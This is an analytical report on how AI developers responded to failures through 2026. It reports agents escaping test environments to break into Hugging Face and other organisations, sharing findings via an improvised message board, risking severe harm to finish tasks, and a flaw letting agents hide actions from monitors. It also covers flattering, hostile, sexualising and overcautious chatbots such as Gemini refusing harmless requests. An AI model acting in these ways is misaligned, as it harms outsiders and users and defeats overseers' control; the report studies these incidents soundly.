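The GPT-5 tests are the best evidence that developers sometimes act on these harms before anyone sues. Nineteen days before Raine's parents sued, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's sycophancy score was about a third of GPT-4o's. But OpenAI was keeping a promise it had made after a public embarrassment, whereas Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 before anyone had reported a biological incident involving its models.

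Parental controls look more like a response to outside pressure. OpenAI introduced them 34 days after the Raine suit. Either it could build them in five weeks or it had already started, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for why ChatGPT lacked them for its first three years.

Character.AI moved more slowly. It gave teenagers a separate model two months after Garcia sued, but still let them talk freely to its characters. Ta Nea's *Character.AI* (2026) dates the ban on these conversations to 25 November 2025, 13 months after Garcia's suit and 21 months after her son's death. The ban went further than California's law required, and further than OpenAI has gone, since OpenAI still offers teenagers a chatbot.

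### Whether the protections have lasted

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had grown attached to the older model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. The restored model had performed worse than GPT-5 on sycophancy, though it was not the flawed April version. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after its first attempt, despite further protests.

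Thubron reports that after the Raine suit OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed restrictions related to mental health a month later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the stricter rules had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. Anthropic had a similar reason for loosening Claude Fable 5's biology classifiers, but it kept blocking the riskiest questions.

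OpenAI has also designed a product for the age group it had promised to protect. On 7 October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated that product, ChatGPT for Teens, an "unacceptable risk". Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), which is unsympathetic to the suit, quotes the finding Oregon relies on, that the product gave no hotline, professional or other medical resource a quarter of the time when tested with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. The test came from outside OpenAI, but it covers only one product, so it can't show whether a competitor's would do better.

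Character.AI's protections depend on who will own the company. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Shutting out minors may have contributed to the bankruptcy, since 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belonged to people who had registered as under 18.

Character.ai's chatbots may have become safer. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 they encouraged users to starve and hurt themselves. After the company added protections, Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. One reporter's trial is only slight evidence of improvement.

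A coalition of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's limits for minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). California's law wouldn't prevent a buyer from doing so, because it regulates companion chatbots for minors but doesn't ban them. On 2 December, Character.AI chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million. Character.AI's chief executive described the new owner as committed to upholding the company's safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

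The states were less confident. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports their complaint that the buyer had not revealed its owners or funding, and that the contract didn't require it to honour users' requests to delete their data. Character.AI says it won't transfer minors' accounts, which protects their old conversations but doesn't stop the new owner from inviting teenagers back.

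## Abusive, false and sexualised output

Emotional dependence on a chatbot mostly develops in private, but other failures were public. A chatbot posted racist abuse on Twitter, a search engine displayed advice to put glue on pizza, and users of an image generator made explicit pictures of a famous singer. Similar failures followed, often at other companies.

Developers repeat failures for different reasons. A company may not use a fix that already exists. There may be no reliable fix, in which case any company that launches the product will repeat the failure, however closely it has watched its rivals. Or a company may have understood the earlier scandal but want the behaviour anyway because it attracts users.

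### Hostile chatbots

On Wednesday 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman on Twitter. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how within hours Tay was repeating users' racist and political abuse, and then producing its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the company took Tay offline within about a day and apologised that Friday.

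Almost seven years later, in February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and this one turned hostile in long private conversations. In two examples from *Bing Unbound*, the chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had taken control of its developers' webcams, and told a married New York Times reporter that he didn't love his wife and loved the chatbot instead.

Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the user's tone, so aggressive users could get aggressive replies. According to Willison, around 17 February Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, and added filters that cut the chatbot off when people encouraged it to discuss its feelings.

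Microsoft began relaxing these limits within about a week. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* later reported a limit of ten turns per conversation and 120 a day. Ten is still below the 15 at which Microsoft had seen trouble, so the company gave users longer conversations, as they wanted, while keeping some margin of safety.

xAI's Grok produced the closest repeat of Tay, on the same social network, now called X. On 8 July 2025, 29 months after Bing's troubles and more than nine years after Tay, Grok posted praise for Adolf Hitler and generalisations about people with Jewish surnames. The same day, xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

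xAI later blamed a software update outside the language model itself. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes its explanation that the update was active for 16 hours and that outdated code had left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. The company experimented with Grok's instructions to find which lines were responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The third read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."

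According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to produce engaging replies, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. In 2023, Microsoft had publicly named copying users' tone as a cause of Bing's behaviour. xAI still instructed its chatbot to copy users' tone, and ran it on a network where strangers could set that tone. This is a fair example of a developer not using a known fix, since xAI could have left out the line or tested it on a few hostile threads first.

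The accident with old code only partly explains Grok's output. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The company wanted a provocative chatbot, though it presumably did not intend Grok to express admiration for Hitler. The three lines xAI blamed were also missing from the published instructions, as Willison noted, so outsiders could not have spotted them in advance.

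Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the instructions at all. Bicking argued that a small change of wording can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have trained Grok less carefully. He offered no test to support this. If he is right, xAI left out a more basic protection than careful instructions.

The July posts came after warnings. thezvi's *No, Grok, No* describes two earlier episodes, one in which Grok kept bringing up South Africa and one in which it was instructed not to criticise particular people. The posts also caused a further problem when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname. It searched the web, found a viral meme about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler". According to Willison, xAI changed the instructions again.

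### False answers presented as fact

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 with an advertisement in which Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft demonstrated the new Bing the day after Google's announcement, too soon to have learned from Google's mistake. That demonstration was also full of errors, as Willison (2023) pointed out in *Bing*, but investors punished only Google.

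Fifteen months later, in May 2024, Google made false answers far more visible when it began showing AI Overviews, short generated summaries, at the top of search results for everyone in the United States. The summaries included advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza and a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat.

Google had tried to prevent the kind of error that Bard made. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that the company built the feature to show only information backed by top web results, so it generally wouldn't invent things. But there was little serious writing about eating rocks, and the system faithfully summarised a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The suggestion about glue came from a joke on a discussion forum. Tying answers to web pages reduces invention, but it can also lend Google's authority to a bad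 page.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing summaries for some questions where they weren't helping. It also said some of the most alarming screenshots, including one about smoking while pregnant, were fake. Yet *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) listed glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation on 12 June, about two weeks after Google described its fixes.

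Google said that fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview produced a violation of its content policies. That figure counts harmful or obscene summaries, so it might not include summaries that are merely wrong. Google described the feature as about as accurate as its older highlighted search results, but gave no accuracy rate for either.

Outside checks suggest much higher error rates, at least for news. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. News is a hard test because the facts keep changing, and the companies have since replaced those models. But all four products had the problem, including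 those from companies with strong commercial reasons to fix it.

Nobody knows how to make a language model reliably accurate, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to learn. But companies decide how often to show an answer and how confidently to present it. Google could have introduced AI Overviews only for questions with plenty of good sources, and some of its fixes moved in that direction. That would have meant showing fewer summaries while Microsoft and OpenAI were competing for the same searches.

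### When one fix causes another failure

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it put people of various ethnicities into historical scenes where they didn't belong, and that it sometimes refused to show white people. The problem came from Google trying too hard to avoid earlier mistakes. The images went viral, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people that same week, on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

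Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation the next day. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid past problems, such as violent or explicit images and pictures of real people. Google also wanted the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for football players, for example. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense, and over time the model became so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

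Google could act so quickly partly because it could switch off one feature and leave the rest of Gemini running. It kept the feature off for about six months, until it had a new image model, and restored it first to paying users. Google made a real commercial sacrifice over images that had mainly embarrassed it, which suggests that a developer can respond as quickly to sufficiently political embarrassment as to danger.

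Like Anthropic's later block on school biology questions, the episode is a warning against treating every protection as progress.

### Sexualised images of real people

In January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free image generator, and had found ways around its filters. Microsoft strengthened the filters within days.

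Twenty-three months later, Grok's users didn't need to get round any safeguards. xAI had added a new editing feature that LexisNexis says let people alter photographs of real people on X with requests such as "put her in a bikini". Elon Musk joined in at first, reposting edited images of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

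Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had produced appeared on 22 January 2026. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated 3 million over 11 days, but it also counted images of men and about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

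CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, and used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, were sexualised. Applying that share to 4.6 million images gives the estimate of 3 million. Because the sample is so large, sampling error would change the total by only about 30,000 either way. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as sexualised, and whether the AI sorted the images correctly.

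Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also didn't look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who edited their own pictures, or people who don't exist. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

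This looks mainly like a deliberate product choice. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points to the "spicy" mode that xAI had already advertised for its video generator, and to internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She concludes that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her article is an opinion piece, and xAI probably didn't intend every result. But Google had tuned Gemini against explicit images and pictures of real people almost two years earlier, so xAI could have known about the danger and a workable way to limit it.

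xAI's own response makes technical difficulty an even weaker excuse. On 9 January it restricted the feature to paying users, and it added further limits after Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). Charging for the feature may have reduced the number of images, but it left paying customers able to make them. In the same month xAI also stopped the separate Grok app from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothes.

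Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people despite the limits, even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

### What the regulators have done so far

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. By October it had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, but had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom is examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content and how it handled complaints. It could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because British law has gaps in how it covers chatbots.

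Ofcom has still obtained changes without a ruling. After talks with the regulator, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, stopped people in Britain from making or viewing pornography with the separate app's image tools and from having sexually explicit conversations with companions such as Ani. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

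The European Commission was still investigating X in early December. Vergnolle reports that X has published three annual risk assessments, as EU law requires, and that none mentioned Grok. She argues that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving built-in services out of these assessments. Ireland's data protection authority opened its own inquiry, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. Nearly a year after the images appeared, the threat of regulation had changed the product more than any finished case had.

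### The four questions

| Failure | What triggered the response? | How fast did it come? | Did rivals adopt the fix? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Public abuse on Twitter | About a day | xAI's chatbot posted similar abuse in 2025 | Yes, Microsoft retired Tay |
| Bing Chat | Users' and reporters' accounts | Days | xAI told Grok to copy users' tone | Microsoft loosened the limits within weeks |
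| Grok's posts | Public condemnation | Same day | Not known | xAI had to change the instructions again within a week |
| AI Overviews | Viral screenshots | About a week | No assistant has a reliable fix | Partly, since the glue advice persisted |
| Gemini's images of people | Viral images and political criticism | Same week | Not known | Google kept the feature off for about six months |
| Microsoft Designer | Images of Taylor Swift on X | Days | Google had similar limits, but xAI launched without effective ones | Not known |
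| Grok's image editing | Governments and public anger | 11 days to the first limit | EU law now requires safeguards | Reuters found that the limits leaked |

In every case, the company responded after the failure became public. Google tested AI Overviews extensively before launch and Microsoft had filters on Designer, so neither was indifferent. But they either launched despite what they had found or missed the failure that followed.

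Most of the companies acted within days of the public noticing. xAI was the slowest to act, over image editing, although the people in the photographs risked much more harm than someone who reads a silly search result. Even within consumer products, speed depended more on whether the company wanted to keep the feature than on how serious the harm was.

It is harder to judge whether rivals adopt precautions, because an assistant that never copies a user's abuse doesn't make the news. Google's attempt to keep explicit images out of Gemini shows that a developer can take precautions before a scandal of its own. Both of the clearest cases of a company not acting on a rival's example involve xAI, so they are better evidence about xAI than about AI developers in general.

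### The EU ban on intimate images

On 2 December 2026 the European Union made it illegal to market or use certain AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban is part of a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act that lawmakers approved after the outcry over Grok. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text.

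A developer breaks the law if it builds a system for that purpose. It also breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from a general system without significant technical changes, and the developer lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. After the Designer and Grok scandals, a company can't easily claim that it couldn't foresee the problem, so the ban gives developers a legal reason to learn from one another's scandals.

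Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €700 million. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000.

The ban may not cover everything Grok's users made. It covers a person's "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, but many of the requests were for bikinis. One of the fake images behind the outcry showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Whether such a picture is illegal will depend on how regulators interpret the wording. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated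 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Enforcement has begun slowly. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. But nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. A large developer with European customers still has good reason to comply because it has revenue to lose and an address where regulators can find it, but many small undressing sites may have neither.

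## AI agents that entered outside systems during tests

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into outside organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. These failures were more serious than an embarrassing answer because some agents took passwords and private data from organisations that had not agreed to take part. No physical injuries have been reported. OpenAI and Google list cyberattacks beside biological weapons in their safety frameworks, so the cases show how developers respond when a risk they call severe leads to a real failure.

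### When the cases happened and when they became public

| Case | Happened in 2026 | Became public in 2026 | Whose environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | September | Irregular, a testing contractor |
| Three other Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | Irregular |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | 18 September | Irregular |
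| OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June | September | Not known |
| OpenAI agents exceed their instructions on US government sites | Summer | 25 September | Not known |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI |
| Meta model enters an outside system | By late July | August | Irregular |
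| OpenAI model enters an outside system in a separate test | By late July | By 18 September | Irregular |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions on the internet | Not known | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI agent reaches a public chatbot during training | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had been taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. They got out, shared what they found with one another, and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. According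 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data from Hugging Face.

Nobody could have learned from this case before 16 July. The dated cases at Anthropic and Google happened before then, and Meta's had happened by late July, so these cases aren't evidence that a company ignored a rival's public failure, as xAI did when it told Grok to copy users' tone. The only case that clearly happened later, on 20 September, was at OpenAI itself.

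### One contractor and four developers

Most of the rivals' cases had the same cause. Irregular built tests in which a model has to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In one case the fictional company had the same name as a real one, which Claude attacked.

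Irregular confirmed in September that the break-ins by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta during its tests were all part of the same issue (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). OpenAI described its case with Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face break-in (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

One mistake that affected four customers is weaker evidence of general carelessness than four separate mistakes. But any of the four customers could have checked the connection. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence when it needed several.

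### Warnings before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. After they had the damaged service repaired, the hacking tests resumed, and the breach followed within days. A year earlier, OpenAI had added biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent on much weaker evidence of danger.

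Anthropic found the incidents only after it began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and it did not find the January case until August. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's later account partly supports this claim, since the company says it generally ran automated reviews after the fact and on only a sample of test transcripts.

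Developers switch off safeguards in these tests, as they do in biology tests, to find out what the underlying model can do. A model that answers a virology question in a test harms nobody by answering, but an agent in a hacking test acts on real computers and can harm outsiders immediately if it gets out of the test environment. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

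Anthropic left a similar gap in its biological safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026 it didn't run its bioweapons classifiers on contractors' chats with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less likely than strangers to be planning an attack, but the protection Anthropic had announced for Claude Opus 4 didn't cover them.

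### Who told the public, and when

Anthropic reacted quickly to OpenAI's failure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its hacking tests on the first day, and identified three incidents on the second. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the incidents, so Anthropic could probably have kept them secret. OpenAI had less choice about disclosure because its victim had already gone to law enforcement.

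Google was slower to confirm its case. Irregular, the contractor, told the developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed its case only in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. It said it had informed the three companies and the authorities. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini stopped each time, but only after entering a real company's systems. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing threats and vulnerabilities was in force throughout, yet the only reported warning to Google came from Irregular.

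OpenAI also took longer to report cases that nobody else had announced. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company discovered the Australian case on 11 August and told the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September. The agent had been looking for figures on public spending on medicines. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) says no patient records were found. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

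Anthropic's first explanation understated its models' role in the incidents. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' behaviour. After more tests, it concluded in September that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. In a simulated test modelled on these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models were still willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time.

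### The pauses

| Measure | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the July break-in | After two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | After the July break-in | 28 August |
| Anthropic stops its hacking tests | 23 July | Internal and outside tests had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Summer | Most had resumed by 31 August, but some were still on hold |
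| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |

The main pauses are over. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* gives the date for its largest run. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a training pause. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, which would have reduced the risk of falling behind. But OpenAI didn't announce its pause until 18 August, so Anthropic may not have known about it when it paused its own training. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its formal promise to pause, but it still paused some training.

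OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum. Its two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 per cent of a year. The loss of research time was smaller, because other work continued during the first pause. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as whatever it monitors, which is similar to the overhead of Anthropic's first biology classifiers.

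OpenAI's second pause followed a much smaller incident. During training, an agent reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no live internet access. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said that after the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI later found that its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some incidents of this kind.

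OpenAI had therefore spent weeks strengthening its defences and still missed a way for an agent to get out. It then paused more of its work than it had in the summer. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes a report in which the company announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models and said it wouldn't resume training the model involved. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on US government sites. The agents in those incidents don't appear to have exposed any non-public information.

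During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack the new defences. The agents found further ways out, which OpenAI says it closed before resuming training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).

The newsletter AI Central reports that OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra from its planned October release after the model failed internal safety tests. OpenAI has since published a system card for GPT-6.2, so it lost one version of the product and some time. Google at first restricted its new Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders, though not necessarily because of what Gemini had done in May.

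### Outsiders inside the companies

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face case. They published 91 pages, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Those dates excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it, so it can look for problems that Anthropic hasn't already identified. The first term is eight weeks, and Anthropic can end the arrangement then because both sides must agree to any extension.

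On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that such access had revealed several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

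### Compared with biology and consumer products

In the biological cases of 2025, developers had safeguards running on the day of release, before anyone had reported an attack. In the consumer cases, most companies acted within days of a public failure. The agent cases look more like the consumer ones in this respect. Although OpenAI called cyberattacks a severe risk and had weeks of warnings, it made its big changes only after its agents had broken into another company.

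OpenAI and Anthropic made far greater sacrifices once the failures were visible. Both interrupted training, which OpenAI had not done over the GPT-4o update and Anthropic had not done over Claude Fable 5's biological abilities.

Anthropic had also acted before any of these cases became public. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It took these steps because it was worried by what it had seen in its own training and by its models' growing abilities, so they are better evidence of foresight than anything it did after July. But Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by contractors.

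The developers were also protecting themselves. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to the company's own network and gained full control of one of its research clusters. A company that can't trust its agents inside its own systems has an immediate business reason to stop and fix them, even if it cares little about outsiders. It has no such reason to act when a chatbot flatters users or a novice asks about viruses.

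## What separates the cases, and whether higher stakes explain it

The table compares the main cases on four questions. Its last row adds child sexual abuse material (CSAM), on which many AI companies made joint commitments in 2024.

| Case | What triggered the response? | How fast did it come? | Did rivals adopt it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 2025 | The companies' own tests and forecasts | In place at launch | Yes, all three within 71 days | Yes, so far |
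| xAI's biological filters | Its own tests, reported after press criticism | Reported 42 days after launch | Three rivals already had similar filters | xAI's claims grew weaker in 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5's block on biology | Anthropic's own tests | In place at launch | No, SpaceXAI advertised the opposite | Narrowed after two months, but kept for virology |
| Open weights from Meta and Reflection | No concern that stopped the release | No response to time | Other developers also release weights | Nobody can recall the copies |
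| Warnings shared between six rivals | Risks common to all six | 20 months after the Forum's launch | All six members | Still running, without published figures |
| Flattery in ChatGPT | Users' complaints | Four days | Partly, since Anthropic's models had similar faults and xAI's got worse | New tests remain, but OpenAI restored an older model for six months |
| Companion chatbots and children | Lawsuits, press reports and regulators | 13 months at Character.AI | No, xAI and Meta took similar risks | Depends on Character.AI's buyer |
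| Hostile chatbots | Public posts and transcripts | Hours to days | xAI repeated the mistake | Partly |
| False search answers | Viral screenshots | About a week | No reliable fix exists | Partly |
| Gemini's images of people | Political criticism | Same week | Not known | About six months |
| Grok's sexualised images | Governments and public anger | 11 days to the first limit | EU law now requires safeguards | Reuters found that the limits leaked |
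| Agents in outside systems | The break-in at Hugging Face | Days, after weeks of missed warnings | Anthropic checked its own tests at once | New monitoring remains, but the main pauses are over |
| CSAM | Abuse already under way | Joint promises in April 2024 | Eleven companies, without xAI | Still in force a year later |

### The pattern and its exceptions

The cases differ more in what prompted developers to act than in how quickly they acted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acted on biological risks before any reported attack, while almost every consumer fix followed a public failure, though often within days.

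Both groups have exceptions. SpaceXAI has weakened its claims about its filters, and Meta and Reflection have released capable models that people can run without any classifier. Google tried to keep explicit images out of Gemini before it had a scandal of its own, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for sycophancy before the Raine family sued. The agent cases fit neither group well, because OpenAI missed weeks of warnings about a risk it had called severe.

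A pathogen would be equally deadly whichever company's chatbot had helped to make it, so the stakes alone can't explain why SpaceXAI and Anthropic behave differently. If higher stakes do change behaviour, it must also be true that some developers believe in the danger more than others do, or are better able to act on it.

### Money

Hardly anyone pays for weapons advice, so a developer loses few customers by blocking it. Flattery, companionship and provocative pictures keep people using a product, so restricting them could drive customers away. Two decisions support this explanation. xAI first restricted Grok's image editing to paying users instead of withdrawing it, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying customers within days of their protests.

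Money also helps explain the open-weight releases. Meta could protect its hosted models without changing how it sold them, but to keep a classifier on Muse Spark Open, it would have had to give up open-weight distribution.

Claude Fable 5 is the main case against this explanation, because Anthropic turned away paying biologists and still keeps its best model from professional biology research. Gemini is another, because Google stopped it from generating pictures of people for about six months. Character.AI gave up even more when it barred minors from open-ended chats, although it did so under legal pressure.

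### Clear and unclear wrongs

Weapons misuse involves an outside adversary, and almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help one make nerve gas. Flattery involves no such adversary, because the user wants it. It is also a matter of degree, since some warmth is polite but too much can feed a delusion. The clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about which answers were acceptable.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. One expert argued that in cases of psychosis and suicide, efforts to make models do what people want may be working "too well", because the models go along with their users.

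This explains the GPT-4o update fairly well, but not Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children or Grok's edited photographs of women, which were both plainly wrong and easy to prevent. Biology is also less clear-cut than the nerve gas example suggests. Anthropic ended up blocking school biology questions because harmless and dangerous research overlap so much.

### Law and liability

If legal duties caused the biological safeguards, the safeguards should have appeared at about the time the duties began. Three laws matter most.

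| Law | Start of developers' duties | Treatment of CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The code of practice names CBRN as one of four risks that signatories must always assess |
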